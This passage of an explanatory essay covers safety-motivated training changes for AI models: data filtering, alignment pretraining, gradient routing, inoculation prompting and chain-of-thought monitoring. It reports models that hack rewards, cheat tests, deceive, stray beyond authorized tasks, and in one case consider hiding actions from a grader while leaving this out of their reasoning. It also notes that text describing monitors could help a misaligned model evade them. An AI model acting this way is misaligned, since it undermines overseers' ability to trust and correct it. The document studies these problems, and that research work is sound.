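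Documents that the filter misses are a bigger worry at production scale. Suppose that 0.1% of the text is dangerous and the filter misses 5% of that. In a run of 550 billion tokens, the model would train on about 28 million dangerous tokens. In a run of 15.1 trillion, it would train on 755 million, more than twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. These tokens would be scattered through the run, which probably makes them less effective, but larger models learn more from each example. A filter that works for a model with 6.9 billion parameters may therefore need to be more accurate for a production run.

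Developers have reason to filter pretraining data strictly at first, because removing too much is easier to fix than removing too little. The team can add removed text back during mid-training, but if the model has already learned material that should have been filtered out, the only thorough remedy is to repeat the pretraining.

Closed developers have also tried filtering. Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss of useful abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, the result is better evidence of the direction of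 the effect than of its size in a frontier model.

According to the model card for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data. This change was easy to approve because the filters had already been used in a production run. But O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mention such filtering do not say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

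### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest example from a production model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026. The company had found that its model got better at hacking with more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of Moonshot's announcement, the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks.

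Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code that the model chooses. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released one on 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

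The cuts therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2). The effect was probably larger than this suggests, because the scores were close to 100%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate for a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. Even so, most of the new hacking ability remained.

This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake and test a fix has many of the skills it needs to exploit the mistake. The facts in a virology paper are easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking skills are from coding.

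This case provides little evidence about filtering all the pretraining data, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot made these cuts after pretraining K3's 2.8-trillion-parameter base. Filtering from the start might remove more of the ability, but it might also harm coding more.

The cuts' effect on performance is also unclear. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5, so it was still a capable coding agent. But the accounts of the release don't include a coding score for the unrestricted version, which is needed to measure how much performance Moonshot gave up.

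*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to keep its open models from pushing out the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release may have met this aim, since Moonshot says that closed models remain ahead. The company also argues that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else inspects.

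But the standard is a lenient one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on three new simulated networks. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and no open-weight model had reached that level before. The release therefore extended what anyone can download and modify, even if it did not extend the absolute frontier. (K3 had been well behind. In an earlier test published by the US standards agency NIST, it completed 17 of 32 attack steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.)

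An attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could also switch to DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. One developer's filter protects the public only to the extent that other open models lack the same ability.

### Alignment pretraining

Alignment pretraining adds or removes text about how AI systems behave. It is meant to influence how a model tends to act, whereas filtering for knowledge limits what the model can do. A model learns to imitate the characters in its training text, and much of the writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. When a developer later asks the model to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on those examples.

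To test this, Tice and colleagues, in a project of the research group Geodesic, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One used ordinary text. Another used ordinary text with documents about AI removed, which were roughly 9% of the total. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

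The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the rest, which came from AI safety textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

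| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The last column shows that the model did not simply memorize answers to situations it had read about. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI. One possible reason is that the good examples often describe an AI system considering the harmful option and rejecting it, while filtered text contains hardly any such choices. Still, choosing between two written options is very different from acting well during hours of work with real tools, and these small models could not do such work.

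The effect persisted after post-training with example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which now makes up much of a frontier model's post-training.

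Developers can also add the examples after the main pretraining run. The team took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples had been present throughout. The extra tokens were about 0.2% of the total, a share that would add about $1 million to a $500 million run, plus the cost of generating the text. A developer could try this on a saved checkpoint and discard the result if it made the model worse.

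The loss of ability is a bigger obstacle. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but scores on some tests fell further. The model with examples throughout lost 11 points on both a school science test and a test of physical common sense. The versions with late examples lost six points on MMLU. A pretraining team that argues over half a point would be unlikely to accept such losses without further work.

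Some of the decline may be chance, since the team trained each model only once. The original text was also heavily tuned for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. A frontier developer could cheaply test how much of the decline is chance by training five models with the examples and five without. At $2 per GPU-hour, ten runs of 20,000 GPU-hours each would cost $400,000.

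### Conflicting examples in post-training

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., September 2026) was a tougher test of persistence. It used models with up to about 110 billion parameters and added the alignment text during mid-training, as a developer short of time might. The researchers invented a game in which the model chooses ships for trading voyages and can either follow a charter of seven rules or make more money by picking the cheapest crew.

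One group of models was trained on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximized profit. Both groups then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. The documents had determined how the model generalized from the examples, as supporters of the method hope they will.

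The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored the opposite motive. After this, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning had overridden 190 million tokens of mid-training. In conversation, the altered charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

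The team also tested whether the models would follow rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, by including examples of five rules and leaving out the other two. Mid-training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. The smaller gains are discouraging because developers want alignment text to cover situations they can't demonstrate in advance.

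Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, text about the charter raised compliance by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable crew.

These results don't contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose post-training data was not designed to conflict with what the model had learned earlier. But production post-training may well contain some conflicting examples, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Tice and colleagues also report that alignment pretraining failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. Alignment text seems to work best when post-training teaches the same behavior,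 but a developer has the least need for it then.

There are reasons not to dismiss the method yet. The trading game is artificial, post-training was much shorter than a developer would use, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do this differently. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to any amount of alignment documents they tried, up to 50 million tokens, so a team that tested only models of that size would have seen no effect.

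### A reversal of expert opinion

Developers who agree that text about AI is important may still disagree about which text to include. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in December 2025. He stressed that the views were his own.

Shah said that two or three years earlier, many people in the field had wanted to add alignment papers and blog posts to the pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. The prevailing opinion was now "more the exact opposite", and Shah would rather filter that material out. One reason is that it may teach the model a malicious character, which could emerge after poor post-training or an unlucky prompt. The other is that it describes the safeguards developers plan to use, which would help a misaligned model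 evade them.

The experiments by Tice and colleagues partly support the first reason. Removing documents about AI made their model choose the misaligned action less often. But adding good examples worked better, even with all the negative text left in, so a developer that cared only about the model's character would not need to filter much. The second reason is harder to test on small models, because they could not use knowledge of a monitoring system to get around it. This reason supports a narrower filter that targets detailed descriptions of monitoring and tests rather than everything written about alignment.

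A model trained without this text would know less about alignment research, and that knowledge was the reason for including the text. Researchers could give the model the papers when they want its help, but a misaligned model with web access could also look them up.

The reversal also shows that when experts are likely to change their minds, it is safer to leave text out early and add it late, because a developer can undo the omission. A team that followed the older advice would have had to retrain its base model from the beginning to remove the text thoroughly. If it had left the text out, it could still have added it in mid-training.

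### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights

A data filter lets through the dangerous documents it fails to recognize, and the knowledge it does remove is unavailable to every user. Gradient routing is meant to ease both problems. The developer reserves some of the weights for dangerous knowledge, trains the model so that the knowledge collects there, and deletes those weights before release. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

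Call the general weights G and the removable weights R. In selective gradient masking, the treatment of each document depends on its label:

Dangerous: run the model with G and R, but update only R

Safe: run the model with R set to zero, and update only G

Uncertain: run the model with G and R, and update both

At the end, the developer sets R to zero. G learns to work without R from the safe documents, so deleting R should do little damage to general ability.

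The method could beat filtering on uncertain documents. When an ordinary filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With this method, once R has learned to recognize dangerous biology from labeled examples, it also responds strongly to unlabeled documents on the same subject. Much of what the model learns from those documents therefore goes into R and is removed when R is removed.

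Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better balance than filtering between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a post-training removal method.

Gradient masking requires far more changes to the training system than a filter, which runs before training starts and leaves the production run's software unchanged. Masking changes both the forward and the backward pass, and the changes vary by document. GPUs normally add up the gradients from a whole batch, so the software has to apply the masks before this step or sort the documents into separate batches.

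AdamW moves each weight according to a running average of its past gradients, so a general weight would keep moving for several steps after its gradient was set to zero unless the software also froze the weight. Muon calculates each update from a whole matrix, so if G and R shared a matrix, dangerous documents would also affect the updates to the general weights. A developer using Muon would probably have to keep R in separate matrices, perhaps as separate experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

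A mistake in any of this could damage the production run or let the knowledge leak into G without anyone noticing. The developer would also have to decide before training how many weights to reserve, and could not easily change the number later. In return, one run would produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, whereas with filtering the developer has to train twice to get both.

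The published tests are far too small to justify that risk. The largest language model in *Gradient Routing* had about 0.7 billion parameters, roughly 1,500 times fewer than the K2 flagship, and the Wikipedia model had 254 million. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked as models grew, but those models had only 8 to 64 million parameters. By the standards developers apply to optimizers, this method is still at the earliest, smallest stage of scaling tests, while filtering is already used in released models.

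### Objections to filtering

Critics point out that much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Vaccine researchers need virology, and security teams need to know how attacks work. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear harm to general ability, but their tests were not designed to measure the loss of this useful knowledge. They tested ordinary biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the dangerous material, but legitimate users would be most likely to notice gaps in those subjects.

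O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive material that only trusted users can access. This works well if the model can use the database as effectively as knowledge it has learned, which may not be true for difficult research. It doesn't work for open weights, because the developer can't control who runs the model. Moonshot instead accepted a high remaining level of hacking ability, which keeps most of both the defensive value and the danger.

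A filtered model's ability to use a database is also a weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, they did well on questions about dangerous biology. An agent with a search tool could find such passages by itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but every defense failed when the team combined fine-tuning with them.

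O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person could use the same search tool without it. This is convincing for facts that anyone can look up and understand, but less so when the hard part is to find scattered papers, judge which are right and turn them into a working procedure, which models now do much better than they did in 2025. Filtering is probably most protective when the knowledge is difficult to find online.

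Another objection is that filtering does little about misalignment in general, and O'Brien and colleagues largely agree. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Other researchers had previously found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognize bad behavior to avoid it.

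The AI-related filter that Tice and colleagues used is a partial exception. It reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, but this was measured on written questions before post-training. Developers have fairly good evidence, at least in small models, for filtering pretraining data to reduce bioweapons risk. They have much less reason to expect a filter to help prevent a model from pursuing the wrong goals, and would have to rely mainly on post-training for that.

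## Safety-motivated changes after pretraining, and why they are hard to put into production

Developers rely mainly on post-training to shape a model's goals and behavior. Although it is fairly inexpensive to repeat, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks safety changes are hard to adopt at this stage. He says his team has plenty of ideas but struggles to get them into a released model.

### A hundred constraints on one set of weights

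Shah told 80,000 Hours that Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can have "random downstream knock-on effects" on requirements nobody expected it to touch.

Small risks add up across requirements, just as they do across a bundle of new techniques. If a safety change has an independent 1% chance of harming each of 100 requirements, it has about a 63% chance of harming at least one.

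Even a harmless change can appear to cause problems. Suppose the team runs 100 independent tests, one per requirement, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless change will then set off five alarms on average, and it has less than a 1% chance of setting off none. Someone has to find out which alarms are real. Shah says that Google DeepMind could do many things to improve safety but can do only a few at a time, because each takes so long.

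The same arithmetic applies to changes that improve performance, and Gemini's pretraining team also limits those through its complexity budget. But a change that raises a well-known benchmark score has an obvious gain to weigh against a small loss elsewhere. Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, so anyone proposing a safety change should explain exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else.

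Filters outside the model are easier to change than the weights. A team can aim filters at particular prompts and update them after release, but filters can't solve every problem. Adding a dataset to post-training is also fairly easy, but sometimes the new data makes the model worse at something unrelated and the team can't use it. Shah would find a dataset compelling if it clearly improved a safety measure without harming the three other measures it was most likely to affect. Methods that several teams have to build together, or that delay the model's answers, are much harder to adopt.

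Shah's role is advisory. If he objects to a launch, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, who used to run safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training. She can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah doesn't want a veto, because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. Dragan's position probably helps, since she is also responsible for the product.

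### The alignment tax

The best-known safety change in post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had a measurable drawback from the start. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then made highly ranked answers more likely. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

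However, the training lowered scores on several tests of reading and translation. OpenAI called this loss an alignment tax. It reduced the tax by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that training maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here r is the predicted human rating of answer y to prompt x. The β term penalizes the model π for drifting from its starting point π₀, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting pretraining text z. Raising β alone did not fully restore the lost ability, and it reduced the improvement in ratings too much. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost ability, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on a few tests.

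Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI soon made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers. The decision was easy because the models were both more useful and safer, and the remaining loss of performance on other tasks was small.

### Inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning can also teach bad behavior. If a coding task checks only whether a program passes certain tests, a model may learn to cheat the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that better checks can be expensive or impossible. Under their method, the developer keeps the flawed training signal but adds an instruction to the training prompts to request the bad behavior, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

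In a toy experiment that illustrates the idea, the training answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the prompt tells the model that it always speaks Spanish. When the prompt is removed after training, the model writes in capitals but answers in English. It apparently learned to write in capitals by default but to use Spanish only when the prompt calls for it.

One explanation is that the instruction leaves less for the weights to learn. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a certain cheat unprompted and a 60% chance when the prompt asks for it. The loss on an example of that cheat is 3.0 (−ln 0.05) without the instruction and 0.5 (−ln 0.60) with it. Training therefore pushes the model less toward cheating in general. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training, regardless of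 its meaning.

In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to reward hacking in its own reinforcement learning. The company was worried that a model that learns to cheat on tasks might start to misbehave in other ways. A research model it had trained did so, though inconsistently. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this model as having a "generic propensity towards misbehavior" rather than a coherent goal.

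By early 2026, Anthropic had put the method into production, using it in its "highest-risk settings" when training Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the method as a backup in training the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. The main defenses were checking the training tasks for flaws beforehand and monitoring the model's behavior during training. A backup was useful because the checks found many flaws but missed some.

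The method was probably easy to adopt because it takes almost no computation and a developer can remove it from any task. Its known weaknesses are good reasons to limit its use:

- The developer has to know in advance which bad behavior to ask for.
- In some experiments, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests, according to Anthropic.
- It gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.
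- It can make a model try the bad behavior sooner. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that models trained this way began giving risky advice earlier in reinforcement learning.

Inoculation prompting also raised a mild warning in another safety check. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate its training tasks from 0 to 100 for whether they might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, and the highest scores went to mathematics problems that used inoculation prompts.

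Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 hacked rewards no more than earlier models despite much more reinforcement learning, except for some overeager behavior when operating a computer through its screen. But the company used several defenses at once, so this result doesn't show how much inoculation prompting helped.

### Automated alignment research and its first production test

AI agents can test many more safety methods than people can, but a developer still has to find out which ones work in a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This resembles the future problem of people supervising models smarter than themselves. Anthropic measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

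PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P_weak is the weak teacher's score, P_strong is the student's score when trained on correct answers, and P is the student's score when trained on the teacher's labels. If those scores are 60%, 80% and 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between P_weak and P_strong.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had half a billion. The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding.

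Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as a method that had recovered 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has apparently not been tested in production.

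The reason for the failure is instructive. The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on questions like this, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

The method therefore changes the label to B. If the strong model instead gives A a 50% chance, the resulting probability of A is 70%, equal to the teacher's reliability, and the label stays A. On Anthropic's production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

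Anthropic asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. The researchers suspect that letting it reason first would have given a stronger signal, so the failure applies only to this version of the idea. Still, developers would send a new optimizer with the same record back for more testing.

Agents did better on more familiar problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods reduced all ten kinds and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

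Anthropic's summary states that these fixes did not degrade capabilities, but scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The agents' methods still passed the capability check because it rejected a model only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 prompts and a score of 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a model could lose nearly 13 points and still pass. Catching a one-point loss by the same rule would take about 32,000 prompts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model is unharmed.

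The team also tried a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Because fixing one kind of misbehavior can worsen another, the team rejected any data that made any of the ten kinds significantly worse. It also rejected data that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested.

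Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the model's behavior, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it chose data specifically to raise the audit score. The team did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Baines and colleagues found can weaken the effect of alignment text. Anthropic calls the results an early positive sign and does not report using the data in a released model.

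### Does caution weigh more heavily on safety changes?

Developers can test a better optimizer on a model with 100 million parameters because the loss falls at once, but they can't use a model that small to test whether a safety method prevents a skilled agent from deceiving its user. If they require the same evidence for every change, they may adopt performance improvements early and leave safety improvements until the model is nearly finished.

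Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran into this limit when choosing models for their experiments. They excluded any model that scored close to zero on a safety test, since it might lack the necessary ability rather than have an alignment problem. They used five models for ten kinds of misbehavior. They also warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so alignment research could get feedback more slowly than performance research.

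Safety tests are often noisier too. One K2-Horizon batch gives 33.6 million measurements of how well the model predicts the next token. To distinguish a 3% rate of bad behavior from a 2% rate, a team needs about 3,800 trials of each version (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold), which is expensive if each trial is a long task. Results also vary with the random seed. In the reinforcement learning experiments with risky advice, some runs of the same model began to misbehave several hundred steps later than others, and some never did within the 2,000 steps.

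Safety methods that work on weaker models can also become inadequate for stronger ones. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its safety examples were ordinary conversations without tool use. This had worked for earlier models, which people mainly used for chat, but Anthropic now thinks the shortage of examples with tools was largely responsible for Claude 4's misbehavior in simulated work as an agent. According to Shah, Google DeepMind did not try to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) until its models could do serious damage if misused. Safety teams may therefore have little time to test a method after a problem becomes serious and before the next release.

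The argument has limits, because some safety methods show their value early, as the transfer to larger models in the August experiments suggests. Post-training is also much easier to repeat than pretraining. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception in tests, but Anthropic fixed most of the problem before release, according to *Alignment is not solved*.

Some safety changes also improve the product. Neither customers nor safety researchers want a coding agent that cheats on tests. Shah gives the example of MONA, a method his team developed to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code to pass them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, success at the end also rewards the test-writing, so the model can learn to write easy tests. With MONA, an overseer scores each step by how useful it expects the step to be, and later success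 does not affect that score. The model therefore gets no reward for writing easy tests, even if nobody would have noticed the trick.

MONA can also prevent a model from learning a brilliant plan that its overseer does not understand. Shah guesses that it would still improve current models overall, because scoring each step gives a model more precise feedback about what it did well. If he is right, a developer could adopt MONA for commercial reasons alone. But MONA would need much more human feedback, and his team's paper did not test whether it improves performance.

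The asymmetry is therefore probably strongest for changes that a developer must make early, can't easily undo, and can evaluate only in a capable model. Storing dangerous knowledge in removable weights is one example. The asymmetry is much weaker for a small post-training dataset, which a team can test on the nearly finished model and remove within days.

### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

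Caution can also protect safety, because some of the most useful safety measures involve leaving a technique out. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or cheating. If the training reward depended on this text, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent while still behaving badly. Developers can reduce this risk by scoring only the answer, which takes no extra computation but gives up a direct way to make the reasoning shorter or tidier.

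The rule is easy to break by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its update on Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning texts to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A different error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's reasoning texts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists more cases of reasoning being exposed to grading.

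Anthropic did not think the errors in its development of Mythos Preview posed significant safety risks, but admitted that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models. Loss curves and benchmark scores would not reveal such an error, just as SmolLM3's loss curve did not reveal its faulty starting weights. Engineers might catch it with a simple automated test that replaces the reasoning in a sample of episodes, keeps the answers, and checks that the rewards stay the same.

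The architecture also affects how much a model has to write down. Shah uses the term opaque serial depth for the number of steps a model can compute in sequence without producing readable text. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return from the top to the bottom only through the next token. The K2-Horizon flagship has 61 layers, so it can do at most about 61 layers of sequential work before writing a token. If a new design passed the model's final vector directly back to the first layer 100 times, the model could do about 6,100 layers of work that nobody could read directly.

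In an ordinary ablation, the new design would look like a clear improvement if it reached the same benchmark scores with 10% less computation, even if it increased opaque serial depth. A developer that values readable reasoning has to add a requirement on opaque serial depth and decide how much performance it would give up to keep that depth low. Shah would prefer an industry-wide limit, since a company that acted alone could fall behind its rivals.

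In December 2025, Shah was fairly relaxed about the risk of losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning. GPUs are efficient because they do many calculations at once, so training a model with long hidden sequences is slow. Models also learn to reason from human writing, and reinforcement learning was not yet powerful enough to replace human-like reasoning with a private language. Even if a model passed on a full set of probabilities for the next token instead of a single choice, researchers could keep only the two most likely tokens and check whether its performance changed. Shah's median estimate was that monitoring would remain useful for four or five years.

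Evidence since then is less comforting. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic saw an episode while training Mythos Preview in which the model considered how to hide its actions from the grader but left this out of its written reasoning.

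These findings show that caution about architecture can only partly preserve visible reasoning. A developer can refuse a design that hides reasoning, but it is unlikely to refuse every improvement to pretraining, even if each one lets the model do a little more reasoning without writing it out. The institute also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Avoiding designs with much greater opaque serial depth is still worthwhile because it slows the loss of visible reasoning and gives researchers more time to develop replacements.

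### GPT-6.1 Astra and the price of failing a safety test

A developer has a stronger commercial reason to adopt safety changes if an unsafe model can't go on sale. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI later said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

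Suppose that a safety change lowers the chance of failing the release tests from q₀ to q₁, that failure causes a delay costing D, and that the change itself costs K, including any loss of performance. It is worth adopting on commercial grounds alone if

(q₀ − q₁) D > K

With the $300 million delay from the earlier example, lowering the chance of failure from 20% to 15% is worth $15 million. Adding alignment text late in training would add about $1 million of computation to a $500 million run. This would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of failure by a third of a percentage point, the text was cheap to produce, and the model did not become less capable. Without a release requirement, the same change might have no commercial value.

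A strict release test means that performance improvements also have to avoid harming safety, much as safety changes have long had to avoid harming performance. If a new reinforcement learning method would add $20 million in revenue but raise the chance of failing the test from 20% to 30%, adding $30 million in expected delay costs, the developer should leave it out.

This works only if the developer enforces the test when it is inconvenient, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay to its next release was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show which training changes, if any, fixed the problem. A developer under pressure might also train its model to pass the test without making it safer. Keeping some tests secret from the people and agents who design the training would reduce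 that risk, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in their experiments on smaller models.

Shah says that testing just before release also pushes evaluators to work fast, because companies try to keep launch schedules short. For dangerous abilities, he is content to rely on tests of a recent earlier model, with a safety margin, because abilities improve fairly smoothly. But small changes in post-training can greatly alter how a model tends to behave, so he thinks developers need to recheck behavior before a launch if their case for safety depends on how the model behaves.

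Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, and Shah thinks a misaligned model could do more damage there because it has more permissions. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. Nearly all of the severe incidents with that model involved earlier internal versions. A developer that runs alignment tests on early internal versions can find faults while there is still time to change the training.
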